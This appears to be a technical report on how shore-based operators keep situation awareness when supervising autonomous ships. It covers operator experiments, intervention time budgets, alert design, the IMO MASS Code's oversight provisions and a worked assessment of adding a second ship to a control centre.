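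Five factors with two settings each give 32 combinations, the same as the number of participants. If the groups were balanced, each comparison in the table is between two groups of 16 people, but only eight people had any particular combination of settings for two factors. In an earlier version, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023) reported that gamers did better in some combinations of fleet size and decision support, and that monitoring time mattered in combination with time pressure. The 2024 abstract reports no advantage for gamers or non-gamers. With so few people per combination, the earlier pattern is weak evidence for hiring gamers.

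The fixed order also makes the takeover easier than it would be at sea. By that point every participant had dealt with one emergency and had reason to expect another, whereas a real operator may have gone months without one.

### How many ships one person can supervise

Veitch and colleagues' comparison of one ship with three is the clearest evidence that each extra ship has a cost. Arholm tried a larger range by dividing the 13 participants into groups that monitored one, three or six ships:

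| Ships | People | Awareness rating (lower is better) | Workload rating (lower is lighter) | Average reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.82 | 1.80 | 37 seconds |
| 3 | 4 | 2.55 | 2.58 | 25 seconds |
| 6 | 5 | 2.61 | 2.66 | 52 seconds |

People supervising six ships felt significantly less aware and more heavily loaded than people supervising one. Reaction times and passing distances did not differ significantly, and the group with three ships reacted fastest. Arholm concluded that the control centre failed to support awareness of more than one ship. That conclusion rests on self-ratings. In the same experiment, people who felt more aware believed they had performed better, but they did not reliably pass other vessels at a greater distance. Each group had only four or five people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in performance.

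The figure of six ships comes from MUNIN, a European research project on unmanned ships that ran from 2013 to 2015. It planned for the operator to check each ship actively for five minutes and then watch all six passively for half an hour. Arholm points out that the project's report doesn't explain how the project tested the number and describes the results as inconclusive. Porathe, who took part in the project, says six applies to the open ocean with very few other ships around, and that an operator could supervise fewer in complex waters and probably only one during mooring.

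Even if one person can watch six quiet ships, two of them may need help at the same time. Suppose that each ship calls the operator at random once in eight hours (480 minutes), and that each call takes 15 minutes. Both numbers are invented. During one call, the expected number of calls from the other five ships is 5 × 15/480 = 0.16, and the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−0.16) ≈ 0.14

About one call in seven would overlap with another. With three ships, it would be about one in sixteen. The true share would probably be higher, because a storm or GPS jamming can affect several ships at once. A better display does little about this, so the control centre needs a second operator who can take the other ship.

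### A time budget for the crossing encounter

An operator can step in successfully only if the alert comes early enough. In the crossing encounter, the time to the closest point of approach (TCPA) is 23.0 minutes at the start, but a turn to 040° gives a closest point of approach (CPA) of at least 1 mile only if own ship makes the turn within about 8.0 minutes. The latest useful time for an alert is therefore 8.0 minutes minus the total time the intervention steps take.

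The table does this for an operator already at the console and for an officer who has to come from a cabin. All times are in minutes:

| Step | Operator at console | Officer from cabin, average | Officer from cabin, slowest | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 1.1 | in next row | in next row | Measured: Arholm's slowest incident, without alarms |
| Recovering the picture | 1.0 | 2.9 | 10.0 | Console: assumed. Cabin: captains' own estimates, from Wróbel and colleagues |
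| Deciding | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Assumed |
| Taking control and giving the order | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Assumed |
| Waiting for the ship to respond | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Assumed |
| Confirming control, with time for a second attempt | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Assumed |
| Total | 5.6 | 6.4 | 13.5 | Calculated |
| Latest useful alert | 2.4 after the start | 1.6 after the start | 5.5 before the start | Calculated |
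| Distance of target at that moment | 5.4 miles | 5.6 miles | 7.4 miles | Calculated |

The figure for the ship's response assumes a two-minute turn, which uses about as much room as a one-minute delay. Most of the other figures are also assumptions, so a designer should replace them with times from the company's own simulator. The small difference between the figures for the console and the average cabin probably reflects the captains' optimism and the bridge officer's help.

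Still, by this budget the alert has to come much earlier than TCPA suggests. When TCPA falls to 15 minutes, eight minutes of the encounter have already passed and own ship should be on its new course. The alarm has to sound at a TCPA of about 21 minutes for the operator at the console, and at 28.5 minutes for the slowest officer coming from a cabin.

A late alert still allows a harder turn. If own ship turned due east (090°), the CPA would equal the target's remaining distance to the north, which is 4.24 − 12t miles, where t is the time in hours since the start. This stays above 1 mile for the first 16 minutes, so even the slowest officer, if called at the start, would be just in time. But the target's crew may have lost patience by then and begun a manoeuvre that could cancel out own ship's turn.

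Earlier alerts also mean more unnecessary ones. At 7.4 miles, an error of 5° in the target's course changes the computed CPA by about 0.27 miles either way, and the target has more time to turn for reasons unrelated to the encounter. An operator at a console can dismiss a false alert in seconds, but an officer who has to dress and climb to the bridge for each one will probably respond more slowly after three in a night.

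### Bridges left unattended

Current plans include having the officer in a cabin. In June 2026, the shipowner Polaris Shipping, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, its autonomous navigation company Avikus, and the classification society ABS agreed to study a "conditional unmanned bridge" for a 325,000-ton ore carrier. According to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026), the bridge would be empty only in low-risk conditions, such as an open-ocean passage. Engine rooms on many ships already work in a similar way, with the duty engineer able to rest in a cabin until an alarm sounds.

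Polaris will use data from its own ships, including the crew's response times, to decide where to set the boundary between a manned and an unmanned bridge. Such data could replace the captains' estimates in the budget. The company should base the boundary on the slow responses rather than the average, because a few quick officers can lower the average so much that half or more of all calls might take longer. An ore carrier of this size also turns more slowly than the ship in the table. If it takes three minutes to respond instead of one, every alert has to come two minutes earlier.

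Alerting the crew early should often be feasible in the open ocean. Radar and AIS can usually detect a large ship well beyond 7.4 miles, and with little traffic around, early alerts disturb the crew less often.

A more serious weakness of an empty bridge is that an officer in a cabin can accept a handover when the software calls, but cannot see when a takeover is needed. In the earlier case of a target making 12 knots instead of 10, the software computes an acceptable passing distance, so it neither turns nor calls anyone. An officer on the bridge has a fair chance of noticing the error by the twelfth minute, because the target still bears 045° when it should have moved to 051°. That leaves about four minutes for a hard turn to 090°.

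The ship therefore needs an alarm that doesn't depend on the same estimate. A simple option is a radar guard zone, which triggers an alarm when any echo comes within a set distance, whatever speed the software estimates for it. With a 6-mile zone, the alarm would sound at the start of this encounter. In the true case, this leaves almost 11 minutes in which a turn to 040° would still give a CPA of 1 mile, which is enough for the average officer in the table but not for the slowest. Near a coast, the alarm would sound all the time, which is a good reason to keep the bridge manned there.

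### Alerts and handover summaries

Existing alarms are a poor model for these alerts. Wróbel and colleagues asked captains about the most stressful call they had answered. Of 37 captains, 18 considered the bridge's messages and alarms effective, 8 partly effective and 11 ineffective. By contrast, 27 rated the officer's spoken handover effective and only one rated it ineffective. In such situations, the captain may learn from an alarm that something is wrong but not what it is.

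Alarms can also hide a pattern. Porathe describes how the diesel generators on the cruise ship Viking Sky set off 18 low-oil alarms between five and nine in the morning of 23 March 2019. Crew in the engine control room acknowledged them, and each cleared within seconds. That afternoon the automation shut the generators down to protect them, and the ship lost all propulsion in a storm and came within about a ship's length of grounding. A single line reading "low oil, 18 times since 05:00" would have been more useful than 18 separate alarms.

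*Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, a study of people remotely monitoring self-driving road vehicles, reports that a visual alert reduced unnecessary interventions. Its test events included vehicles that stayed still after a traffic light turned green, when an operator can usually wait and see. An operator has less time to wait when a ship needs to turn within eight minutes, so the result may not fully apply to ships.

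The captains' ratings suggest that an alert should come with the kind of summary an officer would give. Porathe's Quickly Getting Into the Loop Display shows the problem, the available actions, the weather, the system's own analysis and a countdown to when the ship acts by itself. For the handover in the crossing encounter, the summary might read: "Crossing from starboard, own ship gives way. No acceptable manoeuvre found. Turn to starboard within 5 minutes. If nobody responds, the ship will slow down." A camera image and the raw radar picture should appear beside the summary, because the software's analysis of the situation may be wrong.

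Porathe's screen is a concept and has not had a comparative test. Veitch and colleagues found that people did better with decision support than without it, which is indirect evidence for the screen. Porathe also insists that the automation should never give up control to an unprepared operator. The ship must therefore have a safe action ready before it calls the operator, and must carry it out if the operator doesn't answer.

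### Active tasks, limits and training

The evidence for keeping operators busy is the weakest. In principle, an operator who regularly does part of the work stays aware of the situation. For each new target, for example, the operator could take a bearing from the camera and predict the system's manoeuvre before the display shows it. In the 12-knot case, two bearings taken twelve minutes apart would also expose the error. But no experiment described here has tested such tasks over a full watch, and operators might click through a task without thinking if it feels pointless.

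Porathe prefers to vary the work, with operators alternating between quiet ocean passages with several ships and demanding ones with a single ship. The ship would receive an "operator readiness level" for each period, indicating how quickly an operator could answer. Under the time budget, a ship could wait until 2.4 minutes into the encounter to call an operator at the console, but would have to call an officer in a cabin several minutes earlier. This seems more practical than expecting everyone to stay equally alert, provided the system can detect when an operator has left the console or is busy with another ship.

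Limiting the number of ships per operator has better support, at least for the step from one ship to three. No experiment yet justifies a fixed maximum. A control centre could set its own limit by simulating its busiest realistic hour and checking whether operators still finish within the time budget when two ships need attention at once. The limit should then vary with traffic, so that an operator hands over the other ships before the remaining one enters a strait.

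The most relevant evidence on training is a small 2018 study by Pazouki and colleagues, which Arholm cites. Twelve people supervised a ship's automation, which then failed without an alarm. All but one of those without specific training missed the failure. In the flight experiment, a warning about the aid was not enough. Together, these results suggest that operators should practise with failures that trigger no alarm, mixed into long periods when nothing goes wrong.

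Operators should also practise transfers of control, including ones that go wrong. An instructor could move the steering to another station without telling the operator and measure how long the operator takes to find out which station has it. The crew of the McCain had about three minutes to do this.

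## Checking a ship and its control centre against the MASS Code

Before an operator ashore supervises a ship in traffic, someone has to judge whether that operator will know enough, early enough, to step in. This is usually the job of the flag state (the country where the ship is registered) or a class society acting for it. Since July 2026, their main international text has been the MASS Code. It contains almost no numbers, but under it the company is often expected to write down its own limits and show that it can keep to them. Much of an assessor's work is therefore getting the company to write down those limits before the tests begin.

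### Legal standing and timetable

IMO adopted the Code in May 2026. It is non-mandatory and covers cargo ships under SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, but not passenger ferries, warships or high-speed cargo craft. IMO also asks governments to apply it, as far as practicable, to ships below 500 gross tonnage, which would include many small uncrewed vessels. A flag state uses the Code where the ordinary rules are impracticable or insufficient for an autonomous or remote function, but SOLAS and the COLREGs remain binding.

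Under the timetable in IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026), a mandatory version of the MASS Code should be ready for adoption by 1 July 2030 and enter into force on 1 January 2032. Several governments called this unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. The committee kept the earlier date but accepted that it might have to reconsider.

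Until then, governments and companies are meant to report how the Code works in practice. IMO calls this an experience-building phase. At its May session, the committee ran out of time to design the phase and left it to the next session. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) gives the dates of that session as 14 to 18 December 2026, so as of early December the committee has not yet agreed on a framework or reporting form. It also postponed a Saudi proposal to add human-automation interaction to the Code, so the rules on this are among the least finished.

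### Operational envelope, degraded state and fallback state

The company writes the operational envelope, which describes the conditions in which the ship can operate safely, such as weather, traffic, radio coverage and working equipment. IMO suggests a traffic limit of the form "no more than 'X' ships within six nautical miles" and leaves X open. This count treats fast and slow vessels alike, so a limit based on time would be safer. The target in the crossing encounter starts six miles away and takes 23 minutes to reach its closest point, but a 30-knot ferry approaching head-on would close that distance in less than nine minutes.

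Each system on board also has its own limits, called its operational design domain. The Code's states follow from these two sets of limits:

| State | Meaning | Example in the crossing encounter | What the operator must learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | The ship is inside its envelope | Radar and AIS both track the target | Which functions are autonomous and who controls them |
| Degraded | One system is outside its own limits, but the ship is still inside its envelope | AIS fails and radar still tracks the target | That AIS has failed and radar has no backup |
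| Fallback | The ship cannot stay inside its envelope and enters a predefined state | Radar fails too, and the ship slows down | That the ship is entering fallback, and that it is still in it |
| Beyond fallback | The ship cannot enter or hold the fallback state | The engine ignores the order to slow down | That the fallback has failed |

If fallback fails, the company's contingency plan applies. The Code's provisions on fallback alerts do not cover the return to normal operation. An operator who misses that change might think the ship is still waiting at low speed when it has resumed its route, so an assessor should ask for an indication of the change.

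Whether slowing down is a safe fallback depends on the encounter. Suppose the target approaches from port instead, at the same distance and speed, so that own ship is the stand-on vessel. The target turns 40° to starboard to pass astern, which gives a closest point of approach (CPA) of 2.3 miles. If own ship dropped instantly to 6 knots at that moment, the CPA would fall to 1.4 miles, and if it stopped instantly, to 0.5 miles. A real ship would slow gradually. The Code allows for this problem by calling for more than one independent fallback state where the risk assessment shows a need.

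None of these states covers the 12-knot case, in which a wrong target speed leaves the ship in normal operation until the collision. An assessor who checks only the alerts for each change of state will not test it.

### What each chapter expects of the operator

| Part of the Code | What the operator must be able to know or do | Measurable level or goal |
|---|---|---|
| 8.7 Human oversight | Interpret the system's output, check its decisions and intervene | Goal |
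| 9.2 Human-centred design | Work with a system suited to the operator's tasks, skills and workplace | Goal |
| 9.13 and 10.4 Transparency | Understand how the system works and reaches decisions | Goal |
| 13 Alerts | Recognise a problem, its urgency and the possible actions | Goal |
| 14 Manning and watchkeeping | Stay attentive, and understand the situation before taking over a watch | Minimum qualifications, but no limit on ships per operator |
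| 16 Navigation and override | See the system's information and analysis, and override it at once | Independent override is pass or fail; no minimum CPA |
| 17 Connectivity | Monitor and control the ship even after one failure in the link | Pass or fail against the company's own figures |
| 18 Remote operations | Know the state of the link, what is controllable and from where | Control from one place at a time is pass or fail |

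The only fixed number in chapters 8 to 18 is a minimum of 30 days for keeping logged data. That is short for studying awareness. A company that reviews close encounters every three months would lose most of the records before each review unless it kept them longer.

### Time to understand and take over

Paragraph 8.7.4 calls for "ample time and sufficient information" for the operator to become aware of the situation and take control. Under paragraph 8.7.2, operators should also always be ready to take over "without risk to the outcome of the task". Every takeover carries some risk, so no arrangement could meet this wording literally. A more workable reading is that the company should produce a time budget for each kind of intervention and show that even its slower operators can meet it. Under that reading, an officer resting in a cabin could be acceptable.

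Chapter 14 applies the same idea to a change of watch or command. The incoming operator or master needs enough time to understand the situation before accepting responsibility. An assessor can observe a few changes of watch and ask the incoming operator about the traffic immediately afterwards.

The chapter also calls for watch duties that "maintain operational attentiveness", but it sets no maximum time at a screen. The existing rules on hours of rest limit tiredness but do little about boredom. A flag state may count remote work as sea service when an operator renews a certificate, so someone could stay certified for years without handling a ship. A useful question is when each operator last steered a ship manually, at sea or in a simulator.

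### Transparency on paper and on the display

Paragraph 9.13 is a single sentence that calls for transparency in the system's operation and decisions. Paragraph 10.4 calls for software that is explainable in all its decision-making, but most of its detail concerns methods, data sources and design documents that people can audit. A company could satisfy much of paragraph 10.4 with a good manual, even if the operator is never told why the ship made a particular turn.

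Paragraph 10.7 is more useful to an assessor. It calls for accurate, timely and unambiguous information, and for a way to verify the accuracy of the system's output at any time. The method it gives, "timely indicators of task status", is too weak, because in the 12-knot case such an indicator would correctly show that the system is tracking the target and has no turn planned. The assessor should instead ask the company to point to an item on the display that would reveal a wrong target speed and that is not drawn from the same fused track as the CPA.

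The section of Chapter 16 headed "Situational awareness" concerns the navigation system's awareness, not the operator's. The system should make its information and analysis accessible "as necessary", which could mean always on display or reachable only through several menus.

The best evidence of human-centred design is a record of what went wrong when operators tried the system and what the designers changed as a result. If a company has recorded no misunderstandings, its testing probably wasn't thorough. The Code calls for remote operators to take part in validation, in realistic scenarios, before certification.

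### Alerts for one ship and for several

Chapter 13 calls for no more than one alert per situation, where practicable. The alert should give enough information to understand the consequences and choose an action. A station that serves several ships should sort alerts by ship and be able to pass one ship's alerts to another station. An abnormal condition that affects more than one ship counts as an alarm.

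Chapter 13 is meant to keep alerts few, but chapter 16, on navigation, calls for an alert to the master whenever conditions make it necessary to deviate from the voyage plan. The turn to 040° in the crossing encounter takes own ship 2.3 miles off its route. If the plan allows a deviation of one mile, every ordinary crossing could produce an alert, and a master ashore with two ships in busy water might soon stop reading them. A wider limit reduces the alerts but leaves the master less informed. The assessor should find out what limit the company chose and count the alerts in a simulated busy hour.

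### The link, the override and the place of control

Chapter 17 lists bandwidth, delay and data integrity but gives no figures for them. The company proposes the figures, the flag state accepts them, and they go into the record attached to the control centre's certificate. The link should keep its full capacity after any single failure, which an engineer can test by switching off one component at a time.

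When the link's capacity falls, the ship sends the most important data first. The assessor should ask to see the order of priority. If camera images and raw radar come last, an operator with a weak link still has the chart but can't check it.

The provisions on control are the easiest to test. Only one location may control a function at a time, both the ship and the centre should show which one it is, and a transfer must not cause a loss of control. With these safeguards, the crew of the USS John S. McCain would have been much less likely to lose track of which station controlled the steering. The override should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it overrides, so a button that sends its order through the navigation computer would fail the test.

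### Approval of a control centre and of a second ship

The approval process runs from preliminary design through testing to final approval and operation. Its main document is the concept of operations, which describes the ship and how people and software share the work. Of the other documents, the task allocation summary and the verification and validation plan matter most for situation awareness. The summary should make it possible to evaluate the operators' workload and cognitive support. The plan should cover "incorrect and unexpected inputs", so an assessor has good grounds to demand a test with a false target speed.

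Simulation may form part of the testing but should not replace full-scale tests. A flag state can issue provisional certificates that let a ship sail during testing, within a set area and period. Under the Code, the ship should then have extra protection, which could mean keeping officers on its bridge even though it will later sail without them.

For each ship it operates, a control centre needs a separate certificate and a document that sets the minimum crew. If it operates several ships, it also needs a master plan for watchkeeping, which every flag state involved must approve. The Code sets no maximum number of ships. *Updates on the developments of the IMO MASS Code* (Faivre, 2026) describes an earlier working view that one master ashore might be responsible for several ships, under conditions that IMO still had to settle. The adopted text limits each ship to one responsible master at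 a time but does not settle how many ships a master may be responsible for.

Under paragraph 6.4.2, when a second ship joins a centre whose operators a flag state approved for one ship, it "may be necessary" to review the assumptions behind that approval. The word "may" is too weak when the same people or the same link will serve both ships, because the first approval was based on the operator having only that ship to watch.

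The certificates make this easy to overlook. The centre is surveyed for the new ship, and that survey concentrates on the new ship. The first ship's equipment and list of approved centres haven't changed, so nothing obvious prompts a new look at it, even though it loses half its operator's attention. The watchkeeping plan is the best place to catch this. If a centre loses its certificate for one ship, the flag state should also review the other certificates it has issued to that centre. The Code doesn't extend this review to certificates from other flag states, so an assessor should ask how those states would learn of the loss.

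IACS, the international association of class societies, noticed part of the problem before the Code was final. In *Comments of substance on document MSC 111/5/6* (2026), it objected that the draft certificate linked a centre to a single ship, although one workstation might connect to several, and that nobody had defined the centre's "remote operation capacity". The adopted certificate still names one ship and has no entry for capacity. The attached record has space for limitations, including human ones and the number of control stations, so a flag state can record a limit on ships per operator there.

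### Class guidance and operator competence

Class societies fill some of the gaps. Flag states can authorise them to issue the certificates, and several, including DNV, ABS and Bureau Veritas, publish their own guidelines for autonomous or remotely controlled ships. The Code refers to the class societies' association's requirements for computer systems and cyber resilience, which help an assessor judge the equipment but not what an operator understands. The assessor should therefore ask which guideline the company followed and which of that guideline's figures for delay, alarms or workload it adopted.

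IACS also proposed that the records state the certified software version, but the adopted forms have no separate entry for it. The version affects situation awareness because an update can change when the ship turns, and an operator who learned the old behaviour may misjudge the new one. The assessor can ask for the version on each ship and for proof that the operators trained on it. Sister ships with different versions are a particular risk when one person watches both.

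The Code requires operators to have qualifications no lower than those in STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training, plus training in remote operation. It doesn't specify what that training must cover. IMO plans to write guidance during the experience-building phase and mandatory standards later.

The UK has gone into more detail. MCA's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Pilot Framework* (2025) is a voluntary scheme from the Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA), which intends to revise it after trials. The competence tables in MCA's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework* include several items that bear directly on awareness:

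| Item | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| 1.08 | Explain the duty to intervene, and recognise when intervention is necessary |
| 1.12 | Judge whether information reaching the centre is accurate enough to act on |
| 1.13 | Explain what limits awareness in a control centre, and how their own may suffer |
| 2.15 | Notice a weakening link and assess its effect on the ship |
| 3.03 | Give and take control between stations without losing it |
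| 4.11 | Recognise unreliable sensor information, and not act on scanty information |

Item 1.13 is unusual because it treats poor awareness as a normal workplace hazard instead of a personal failing. Item 4.11 repeats the COLREGs warning about scanty information. That warning suits remote work well, but an operator who waits for perfect information may act too late.

The weakness is how candidates prove these skills. For each item, the MCA accepts one or more of four methods: an approved course, simulator training, practical training or an examination. A candidate could therefore pass an examination on recognising when to intervene without ever having noticed a fault during a quiet watch. The tables set no time limits either. A certificate under this scheme would be useful evidence that an operator knows the hazards, but it couldn't show that the operator can manage two particular ships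 at a particular centre.

### A worked assessment of a second ship

Suppose a company supervises ship A, a coastal cargo ship with nobody on board, from a control centre and wants to add its sister, ship B. One operator would watch both. A colleague in the next room could take over either ship within three minutes. The company claims that this would be as safe as the current arrangement.

The assessor first divides that claim into parts that can fail separately. Minutes count from the start of the crossing encounter, with the target six miles from ship A:

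| Claim | Evidence to ask for | Test to run | Result that would fail it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator keeps track of both ships | Workload estimate for the busiest hour | Freeze the simulator while the operator is helping B, and ask about A | More wrong answers about A than when A was the only ship, beyond a margin agreed in advance |
| The operator can answer A while B needs help | Response times, including the slowest | B's radar fails just before A calls for help with the crossing | No order to turn A by minute 7 |
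| The operator can catch an error without an alert | List of independent sources on the display | A's picture has the target at 10 knots when it is making 12 | No order to turn A by minute 15 |
| Orders reach the right ship | Procedure for transferring control | Transfer B to the colleague during A's encounter | An order reaches the wrong ship, or two stations can steer the same one |
| One failure does not cut off either ship | Diagram of both links and their shared parts | Switch off each shared part in turn | Either link falls below its recorded capacity |
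| Both ships stay safe if the centre fails | Fallback plans for A and B | Cut the centre's power with both ships in traffic | Both ships need the same person at the same time |

The time limits come from the encounter. The second test allows 7 minutes, which is the 8 minutes available for a turn to 040° less one for the ship to respond. The third test allows longer because there is no call for help. It fails only if even a hard turn to 090° would come too late to leave a mile of clearance.

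Calculation alone shows that the second claim fails, before any simulator test. The time budget for an operator at the console was 5.6 minutes. If the operator has to stay with B until the colleague is ready, the total rises by 3 minutes to 8.6, which exceeds the 8.0 available. The company could put the colleague at a console, set ship A to alert the operator at least 36 seconds earlier, or show that B's fallback state is safe enough for the operator to leave B alone for a few minutes. At the encounter's closing speed, an alert one minute earlier would come when the target is about 6.3 miles away instead of 6.

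Suppose the company moves the colleague to a console and the operators then pass the second test in all 20 runs. The true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, or about one in seven, at 95% confidence. If the chance of failure in each run is p, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when n = 20 and p = 14%. To rule out a failure rate above 5% with the same confidence, the company would need 59 runs without a failure. The runs should also involve many operators, because 59 successes by the centre's best operator would be little evidence of how the others would perform.

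Few centres have enough operators for that, so the assessor will probably have to decide on weaker evidence. The assessor could reasonably issue a provisional certificate, require officers on ship B's bridge during the trial, and set a limit in the centre's record. The entry might read: "One operator may supervise both ships only in open water, with no more than two other vessels within six miles of either ship and a second operator at a console."
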